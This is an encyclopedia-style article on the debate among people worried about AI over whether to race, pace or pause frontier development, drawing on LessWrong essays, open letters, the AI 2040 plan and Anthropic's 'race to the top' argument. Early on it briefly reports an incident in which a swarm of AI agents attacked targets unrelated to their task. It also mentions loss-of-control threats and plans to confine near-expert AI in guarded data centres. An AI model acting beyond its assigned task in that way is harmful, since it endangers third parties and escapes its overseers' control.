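# Racing to Build AI or Coordinating on Caution: The Debate over Cooperative AI Safety Strategies

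## What the choice is and how it came to be argued over

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe disagree about what to do. Some want careful developers to reach powerful AI first, or at least to stay among the leaders while they learn to make it safe. Others want all developers, including the careful ones, to slow down or pause. As Axios summed up the dilemma in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a company risks falling behind if it slows down and losing control of what it builds if it presses ahead.

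Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others, including Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Capabilities are what an AI system can do. Alignment is the work of making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, being able to break into a computer network is a capability, and whether a model does so without being asked is a matter of alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a real incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The worry is that AI systems will become more capable faster than anyone learns to align them, up to and past superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task.

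Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and where people worried about AI came to meet. Employees of frontier AI companies post there, and so do campaigners who want those companies to stop. Many of them use pseudonyms.

### Why people who fear AI also build it

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all co-founded their companies, and all three have signed a warning about human extinction from AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has explained at the greatest length why he chose to build AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls joining the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, and working on AI's risks by 2016. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, rather than being fixed. He therefore argues that a company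 that does these things well can lower the risk from the whole industry if others copy it, which he calls a "race to the top".

Amodei and his colleagues worked at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic in 2021. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that they left because they did not feel OpenAI's leaders were taking their concerns seriously.

The reasoning depends on the premise that a sizable number of other people can and will build powerful AI. If that premise is false, a careful company is just one more builder of a dangerous technology. Much of the later dispute is about how far the premise holds, and how far the careful companies have themselves made it true.

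### Racing, pausing and pacing

Racing means going faster than one otherwise would because a rival may get there first. A driver who would normally cross a car park slowly is racing if they speed up because another car is heading for the last free space. A company that moves fast because it sees no danger is not racing in this sense, though it may cause others to race.

A pause stops some or all frontier development for a time, as when a town closes a bridge until engineers have inspected it. Somebody has to decide when it is safe for development to resume.

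Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities improve without stopping development. As Amodei describes it, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they do.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) used "slowing down" to cover slower progress overall, moving effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. A person can therefore favour slowing AI but oppose a pause, as Amodei does.

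It also matters who slows down. Unilateral restraint means that one developer or country holds back whether or not the others do. Many people who would welcome a joint slowdown oppose a unilateral one, and arguments against one are often used against the other.

### From not speeding AI up to slowing it down

- Before 2022. People worried about AI widely accepted that they should not speed it up, but mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. Grace, who is careful to say that she saw only her own corner of the community, agreed with the LessWrong writer lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.
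- 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander set out reasons to dislike the idea of slowing AI, and in December Grace's essay answered them and others. Slowing down became a much more popular position in the years that followed.
- March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
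- 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 22 October 2025. Scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people can build it safely, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
- 4 June 2026. Anthropic proposed a worldwide agreement to pause the development of new frontier models temporarily, or at least to slow it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). By November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, while still asking for a slower pace.
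- 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point that thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.
- 12 September 2026. Amodei called for pacing, and within nine hours Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed him, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

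### What people signed in 2023 and 2025

The signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders did not sign. Because the statement proposed no remedy, both people who meant to build the technology carefully and people who wanted nobody to build it could sign.

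The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and so did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him and reports a poll that the institute released with the statement. The poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable,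 while 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure does not support that conclusion, because someone may want regulation and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

### Tegmark's two camps

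Around the launch, Tegmark (2025) posted an essay on LessWrong, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, that used the new statement to divide the community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B's position is "don't race to superintelligence", because its members believe the result would be uncontrollable, or would end in tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

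He thought the two camps also differed on policy. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which stay off the market until they have passed clinical trials and independent experts have approved them. He complained that most people, including top decision-makers, do not know the two camps exist and think people are simply for or against AI. As evidence that the camps are real, he reported that he had invited the heads of all the US frontier developers to sign the 2025 statement and that none did.

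Refusing to sign is weaker evidence of which camp someone belongs to than this suggests, because some people have reasons that are not arguments for racing. Tegmark mentions an employee of a leading company who would have signed but feared for his career. In the comments, an OpenAI employee declined because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and because he expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. Another commenter, who had signed in 2023, accepted the 2025 text's safety condition but objected to its condition about public support, pointing out that the public had once opposed seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine.

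The camps also don't match people's policy positions well. In November 2026 Amodei, whom Tegmark's scheme would put in camp A, proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments and limits on the speed of AI development. He also denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Under the post, a commenter called Raemon granted that the distinction was real and important but objected to the question in the title because answering it means picking a side. He argued that readers would do better to examine a particular belief and keep their identity out of it. A second commenter feared that people who were quietly changing their minds would cling to their old views if somebody assigned them to a camp, and cited American climate politics, where people's beliefs came to follow their party. A third doubted that the climate example applies to an international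 problem. The sharpest reply to these objections was that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it had been passing as a single alliance, and that anyone who believes the second group's plan will kill everybody has to be able to tell them so. That is fair, but one can say it without the camps, and a member of the campaign group Pause AI described how the camps could put off potential allies. He could picture someone at Anthropic who took the company's own pessimistic scenario seriously and might sign the statement without wanting to join camp B, and he wanted to work with that person.

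Raemon also objected that camp B merges two views, "never build superintelligence" and "don't build it until it can be done safely". Several people replied that the difference has no practical effect yet, since supporters of both views want the same moratorium now. This is probably right for the near term, but people who want superintelligence eventually would have reason to resist any measure that made it permanently impossible.

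One commenter was annoyed that Tegmark had left out his position. He wanted to try for "great global coordination" and also invest in safety in case that failed, but he did not want a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. These views are compatible but fit neither camp, and the combination may be common. Another commenter summarised an informal poll of LessWrong readers in which a global pause, starting now, drew the strongest support, pausing unilaterally drew almost none, and most opposed never building human-level AI. Only about thirty self-selected people voted, so the result is weak evidence, but it suggests that whether to act alone or together divides these readers more sharply than whether to race.

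A post written in reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, described the debate in terms of two projects instead of camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People working on Plan 2 can consistently hope that Plan 1 succeeds, and the post argues that they should support it publicly, especially because Plan 2 gets far more money (the post gives no figures). A commenter objected that the plans conflict in one respect, because people who have given up on stopping the race and trust their own approach to alignment have a motive to race faster. If so, the plans are compatible only as long as the people working on Plan 2 do not need to lead the race.

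### The positions and the points in dispute

Grace's essay is the fullest early case for deliberately slowing AI. Anthropic's founders and their defenders hold the opposing view, that safety-minded companies should build at the frontier. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues instead that people worried about AI should seek less control over others.

People who hold these views disagree about whether developers are in a race and whether safety research speeds up capabilities. They also disagree about what would be gained or lost by delay, whether slowing down would give China the lead, and how far anyone can rely on a company's promise to stop under stated conditions. Since September 2026, they have also argued about an attempt by the companies to slow down together.

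## The case for deliberately slowing AI development

### The posts that opened the argument

In April 2022 the LessWrong writer lc asked why people who expected AI to kill everyone were doing so little to delay it. The post, *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, compares AI with Iran's nuclear programme as Israel sees it. Israel builds missile defences in case Iran gets the bomb, but it also tries to delay the programme through sanctions, sabotage and attempts to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. lc doubted that Israeli strategists would give up on delay just because somebody told them Iran would eventually succeed. Alignment research corresponds to the missile defences, and lc argued that the less hope people have for it, the more effort they should put into delay.

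lc intended to use persuasion. As a trial, lc had joined the online chat of EleutherAI, a group that releases language models openly, and spent about an hour arguing with its members that their publications were bringing disaster closer. Some admitted that one publication had been a mistake. lc thought the conversation had helped but was not sure. The members already agreed that advanced AI was dangerous, so the episode is weak evidence of how researchers who disagree would react.

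By late 2024, lc's post and Grace's later essay were the top two posts in *Slowing Down AI*, LessWrong's list of posts on the topic, with 676 and 551 points from readers' votes.

In August 2022, Scott Alexander published *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one happy community whose members went to the same parties, which was how he saw relations between the people building AI and the people afraid of it. His readers kept asking why the second group did not oppose the first, and he gave three reasons.

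One was the fear of losing an arms race. A campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those susceptible to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead would then pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044.

He also doubted that the whole world could coordinate. Regulation could slow all American companies together, but it would not bind China, and he said an agreement with China sounded "really hard".

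His last reason was that opposing the companies would betray an alliance that was working. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most of the researchers AI safety still hoped to recruit liked AI research, and such opposition might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Alexander recognised that the arms-race objection depends on the dates, which he had made up. He noted that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of alignment research might matter more than who was in charge. The objection also applies only if some companies slow down and others do not. He reported that when he told AI policy researchers how hard an agreement with China would be, they usually asked whether it would be harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

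### Grace's double standard

Grace's essay, published that December, centres on the same comparison. In her telling, people who feared AI spent a decade and a half trying to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness, a project that outsiders found wildly ambitious. When it went badly and someone suggested stopping the dangerous AI instead, the same people replied that coordinating so many humans was unrealistic. Grace calls this an error because, although slowing AI down may be very hard, it is far from obvious that it is harder than designing a safe version of a machine that could take over the world and finishing before anyone else builds an unsafe one.

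Her first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research is a strong "probably", and she mainly wants people to think about it before ruling it out.

Grace suspects that many objections come from treating every force as either zero or infinite. People dismiss a delay because it can't last for ever, or a regulation because it would miss some dangerous projects. Yudkowsky, whom she quotes, had argued that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Grace accepts that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but thinks those years could still be worth having, because safety research would continue, relations between countries often change, and public opinion can shift as fast as it did in February 2020. Delay can also cause problems, such as an overhang, a build-up of unused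 computing power that allows a sudden jump later. Grace finds the arguments for going fast plausible but thinks they could go either way.

Grace counts shifts of effort and safety requirements as slowing down, so she can list many practical steps, including limiting the supply of computing power, persuading funders to stop, and publishing less. Her model for publishing less comes from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Scientists could send a paper to a journal to establish that they had made a discovery first, and ask the journal to hold back publication.

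Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, commented on Grace's essay that he agreed with many of her specific points but thought the title did not fit them. He said that reducing investment in computing power, moving people to safety work and showing more restraint about deployment are quite different things, and that he and his colleagues would not call all of them slowing AI. He was right that a company can do one without the others. If it trains a model as fast as it can and releases it six months late, it has shown restraint, but its research may be no slower. Grace would presumably answer that requiring safety before particular developments slows progress as a side effect, which is why she included such requirements. Still, two people who both favour "slowing down AI" in her sense may support entirely different measures.

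Another advocate, who wrote the 2022 post *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, later moved towards Brundage's end of this range. A year after the post, they called its argument emotional and not very careful. They still thought that many of the reasons given for dismissing a slowdown looked "pretty dumb" in hindsight, but now preferred to require that new systems be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can work out what is going on inside them.

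### Technologies that people have held back

Grace's main evidence that restraint is possible comes from other technologies. She argues that the world pursues very few of the technologies open to it, although many people assume that somebody will build anything feasible and profitable. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed drastically, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning, the genetic modification of food and vaccines against strep A. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander had made a similar point, citing the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power.

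She adds that economic incentives can be weak even when nobody is trying to resist them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is a good argument against inevitability in general, but it is less helpful for AI, because companies are already investing heavily in it.

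The strep A case shows that a regulator can hold back something valuable for decades, but the number of deaths suggests that doing so was unwise. Grace herself says that societies commonly slow technologies out of caution that is probably excessive. Her argument requires only that restraint happens, but whether these cases are useful models for AI depends on how similar they are to it.

The most encouraging precedent is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In the 1970s researchers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and at the Asilomar Conference in California they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work that still prohibited certain experiments. As with AI, the people doing the work raised the alarm before any disaster and without knowing how large the danger was. They used the moratorium to work out the conditions for restarting,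 which is what most advocates of an AI pause want to do.

AI development differs considerably from the biology research discussed at Asilomar, though. The biologists were a fairly small group of mostly academic scientists who relied on public grants, and few worked for companies whose survival depended on the next experiment. They also had a rough idea of what precautions would work, since laboratories already had ways to contain dangerous microbes. AI developers have investors and paying customers, and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that researchers can agree to stop briefly than that a pause would last until they had solved a hard problem.

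Human cloning and genetic modification bear more directly on the fear of foreign rivals. Grace observes that almost no country pursues them, even though they might make a country more competitive and governments have no explicit agreement against them. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. So countries with very different politics can separately adopt the same prohibition.

But a government that allowed genetic enhancement would wait decades for the children to grow up, and rivals could copy most of what it gained in the meantime. A more capable AI model can bring money or military advantage within months. Cloning also provokes widespread moral disgust, which most uses of AI do not. The case is evidence against the claim that countries always seize any competitive advantage, but it is weak evidence of how they behave when the advantage is large and quick.

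Human-level AI is also harder to define in a rule than most of the technologies on the list. It is fairly clear what counts as cloning a person, and nuclear regulators can look for radioactive material. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten asked how anyone could write a rule against human-level AI that left safe machine learning alone, when nobody knew how to build human-level AI. The reader compared AI regulation to organising nuclear safety before anyone knew that bombs could be made from uranium.

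Grace thinks a slowdown needs less precision than this. She argues that ignorant regulation slows things down all the time, usually by accident, and that obstructing a field takes much less understanding than steering it. That is plausible, but a clumsy rule can also push effort in an unwanted direction. In the LessWrong discussion of her essay, one commenter guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring human-level AI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from building bigger models to finding better algorithms.

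### Coordination by information, norms and stigma

Grace believes that people who call coordination hopeless are usually picturing a global treaty that every party has a reason to break, but much coordinated behaviour is nothing like that. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit and everyone knows this. Few people wear Victorian dress, even if they find it beautiful, because it would be odd. Rules about what one may say in public can spread from a small core of believers, because other people fear punishment for breaking the rules and sometimes for failing to punish those who do.

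Grace sees a use for each of these mechanisms. If AI is so dangerous that building it is bad even for the builder, accurate information might be enough to stop people, as it is with sand. If the danger is less clear, stigma could still keep people who aren't fully convinced out of the field. Different countries could also pass similar laws without negotiating them, because no government wants to lose power to machines whose goals it can't check. Separately, she uses simple games to argue that developers may not be in a race that rewards going faster.

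A good objection to the comparison with sand, raised on LessWrong, is that developers choose whether to build a model slightly better than the last one, not whether to build superintelligence. Building the slightly better model has usually gone well. One of these steps may kill everyone, but people disagree about which one, and if ninety-nine developers stop in time, the hundredth can still take it. Information can deter developers in the way the comparison suggests only once people agree about which system is deadly. Norms and stigma are more promising because they can discourage a whole line of work even if nobody has identified the dangerous step, though they would discourage harmless work too.

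Another commenter doubted that public worry would lead to much, because people were more worried about climate change than about AI, and fossil fuel production continued. Someone replied that genetically modified crops were a fairer comparison, because they were new and governments could restrict them without large immediate costs, whereas the whole economy already ran on fossil fuels. If that is right, restricting AI will cost more as the economy comes to depend on it. That would be a reason to act early, regardless of when one thinks AI will become dangerous.

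Grace was optimistic about persuading people of the danger. The median machine learning researcher in a survey she cites put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%, and she had never found it hard to discuss the risk with strangers, including taxi drivers and her therapist. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Later events count against that guess. Within six months, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies went on building more capable models. Each may have thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and convincing them of the danger doesn't solve that problem.

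### Whether calls for caution make enemies

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes had argued more strongly than Alexander that trying to slow AI would alienate researchers. In a passage that Grace quotes, he predicts that regulation to slow AI research would fail because voters and politicians like science that cures diseases and creates jobs. He says the attempt would also lead AI researchers to see people worried about safety as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

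Grace particularly dislikes the idea that asking for slower progress means defecting against friends. She argues that caution serves AI researchers' interests too, since they presumably do not want to destroy the world and many of them think AI might. They also have no moral right, in her view, to endanger everyone else. She asks why cooperation should require the safety side to keep quiet about what it wants while the other side builds dangerous AI. If people fear that AI companies will retaliate, she thinks they should say "we might get punished" and leave out the moral language. She also points out that the people asking for a slowdown need not come from the AI safety community, since many others have a stake in the outcome and no friendship with AI companies to betray.

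This rebuts the charge of betrayal, but the practical worry remains, because a company can cut off access to its models whether or not its reasons are fair. For similar practical reasons, one commenter on lc's post had argued for years against calling for a ban. The commenter reasoned that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists nearly all agree, and that AI was in a worse position, as if the only acknowledged climate experts were petroleum engineers. It therefore seemed best to win over the industry first. The commenter abandoned this view after coming to expect human-level AI around 2030 instead of 2040, and after losing confidence that a ban would get easier as the danger became more visible.

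More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 letter asking for the tools to slow AI development, which suggests that a good number of them don't see talk of slowing down as an attack. The letter doesn't show how colleagues who didn't sign view such talk.

Working with allies outside the field raises a different problem. Alexander had imagined a coalition of labour unions, civil libertarians, anti-technology conservatives and campaigners against biased algorithms. A commenter on Grace's essay expected such groups to use their influence for their own causes, so that privacy campaigners would win privacy rules but do nothing to limit the size of AI models. A later reviewer on LessWrong ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022 and could see how alliances would help to slow AI. But the reviewer found it hard to be in an alliance without taking on its beliefs,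 and feared that once the subject became a matter of public advocacy, it would be too late for a sane conversation about the downsides.

### The proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040

The most detailed current plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. This non-profit research group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. The group calls the new scenario Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040.

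Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), those problems include loss of control over AI, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

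Alexander, whose objections Grace had set out to answer, now supports the plan and wrote some of it. As he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, locate existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Few companies design these chips and few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would find many of the others through sales records. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them. Developing the technology to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two.

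Tracking chips partly solves the problem of where to draw the line. Inspectors could look for chips as they look for radioactive material, and nobody would have to predict which programs will be dangerous. This works only as long as dangerous AI needs many chips.

In the early 2030s companies would train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They would pause mid-decade, once AI was about as capable as the greatest human experts. The project believes that people could keep such systems confined to guarded data centres even if they were not fully aligned, and could get useful alignment research out of them. Kokotajlo wants the companies to disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let outsiders check the companies' work. Governments would give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons only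 once they were very certain that it was aligned, which the scenario places around 2040.

Alexander's main argument against waiting longer is that the deal would fall apart. The START agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would need more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train a dangerous model on hardware that is easy to hide. The AI Futures Project still takes a full stop seriously, and says the choice depends on how long a deal would hold and on whether more capable AI would help with safety research early on. People who expect a stable agreement, or who doubt that partly aligned AI can be trusted with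 alignment research, have reason to prefer a full stop.

Critics who want AI to advance as fast as possible have attacked the plan as doom-mongering. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the economy grows by more than 100% in some years, and the US government pays each citizen $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The plan is a slowdown only compared with what the project expects to happen otherwise. If AI turns out to be much less powerful than the project expects, the controls on chips would remain but most of the promised growth would not come.

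The politics are the least developed part of the scenario. By design, the United States makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else follow their own interests. China agrees partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that American politicians would first have to accept the AI safety community's whole picture of a race to superintelligence, and that a government that accepted it would be more likely to take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands. Kokotajlo defended the scenario in the Axios interview by arguing that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

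The AI Futures Project later published narrower, tentative proposals, in August 2026, for pacing AI development within the United States, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. Domestic rules would not need China's consent, which leaves them open to the objection about China that Alexander raised in 2022.

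## The case for safety-minded companies building at the frontier

No plan to slow AI development is in force, so people who fear AI still have to decide whether to help build it. Anthropic's founders chose to, and Amodei explains why in his two essays from autumn 2026. The argument has four premises: somebody will build powerful AI, the danger depends on how they build it, safety research needs the most capable models, and a careful company at the frontier can influence the others to adopt better practices.

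### The four premises

Amodei accepts the premise that others can and will build powerful AI, and adds in his September essay that refusing to build it deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic reasons similarly in a text it wrote for its AI model, Claude, which calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quoted this passage and replied that the real risk is the rich and powerful keeping the technology to themselves. If so, how careful the leading company is matters less than who gets to use what it builds.

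Amodei thinks the danger from AI depends on who builds it, whether the danger comes from people misusing a model or from developers losing control of it. Besides careful training and testing, he stresses developers' ability to look inside a model and their willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, says people's opinions of the company depend on whether they think the risks can be managed this way. He thinks the world needs a competent company that cares about safety if Anthropic's methods can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those methods.

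Amodei holds that safety research needs capable models because researchers can learn little from weak ones. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from models. But if the models of 2023 were of so little use for studying alignment, research was not much of a reason for Anthropic to build them, except to be in position when better ones arrived. Safety research also requires only access to frontier models, which a company can have without building them. Outsiders can study a model that another company trained, but they need that company's permission, and they can't decide how it trains the next one.

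The case depends most on the premise that a careful company will lead its rivals to be more careful too. Such a company makes its own models safer, but it also adds competition, so total risk probably won't fall unless its rivals change.

### How the race to the top works

Amodei's most concrete example of the mechanism is hiring. He writes in the November essay that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of the risks help society oversee the whole industry.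 He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens bit by bit and out of sight.

The hiring argument is plausible, because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But it works best for practices that recruits can see and that a rival can adopt with little sacrifice. A company that learns it is losing candidates over its safety reports can publish better ones, but it is less likely to delay its best model by four months to win them back, since many researchers also want to work on the best model.

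Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. He says the race to the top can work for a company that is not in the lead, but it works better for the leader, and "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes, but that its record still vindicates the approach. Agreeing with him requires believing that the improvement in other companies' behaviour outweighs the time lost to faster development, and both are hard to measure.

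### Practices that spread

The best-known practice that AI companies may have copied from one another is the scaling policy, a document in which a company says what safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic published its first one on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

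The order fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic was not the only influence. ARC, a research non-profit, was promoting the same idea in autumn 2023, and the British government was asking companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Anthropic probably made it easier for the other companies by showing that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business, but they might have written something similar anyway.

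Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as part of the policy's most significant update yet. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat, including by companies that had broadly prohibited military work and now sought it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that gradually reversed such bans between 2024 and 2026. Each may have had its own reasons, but competition for contracts can presumably spread bad practices if competition for staff and customers can spread good ones.

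The index, from Tegmark's institute, also shows that companies have improved unevenly. OpenAI now leads on risk assessment, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If the top-ranked companies put strong pressure on others to improve, xAI should have improved too, unless its recruits and customers care less about safety than other companies' do. However, a company's rank can also change because other companies improved or declined.

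The latest case is harder to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have been reacting to the same events, such as the sudden speed-up in AI research, more than to each other. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and within weeks a White House accord with AI companies had advocated similar steps for the industry. When Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI answered within hours with safety principles of its own. This sequence resembles a fast race to the top, but InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) points out that OpenAI had published a new safety framework on 18 November, before the essay appeared. OpenAI had also been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer, and Anthropic credited it for this in a footnote to the essay.

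OpenAI has also set an example by publishing a closely guarded measure of how well its models predict text. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) calls this a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for nearly two years and led a research infrastructure team there. If OpenAI can set an example too, that is good for safety, but it weakens the argument that Anthropic in particular has to be in front.

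### Releases that made rivals hurry

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a release speeding up a rival, and a comparison with OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 makes it unusually good evidence. According to the journalist Karen Hao, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they declared a "code red", merged their two AI laboratories and began building what became the Gemini models. Chinese investors also started funding very large models in earnest only after ChatGPT. Google's leaders and these investors acted in response to a popular product, after a powerful model had not been enough to move them.

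Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it then. By its own account, it chose to use the model for safety research. This may have delayed the race to release chatbots by a few months, but OpenAI then started it with ChatGPT. Defenders of Anthropic can fairly cite the episode as evidence that one company's restraint does not hold back the others. It also shows how much depended on one company's decision to release a product, which makes it hard to argue that the race was bound to start when it did.

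Evidence about Anthropic's own effect on its rivals is weaker. Zarkesh believes that the company significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Zarkesh says it also helped China through distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Zarkesh saw the company from inside, but the letter does not give a dated case of a rival changing course because of Anthropic, as Google did because of ChatGPT. Still, Amodei agrees that Anthropic accelerated the race, so the dispute is about how much.

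### The charge of moderate accelerationism

A 2025 LessWrong post argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start, meaning that they took actions that sped AI up considerably while giving flawed reasons for thinking they were making it safer. The author described the post as a case for one side, not a balanced analysis.

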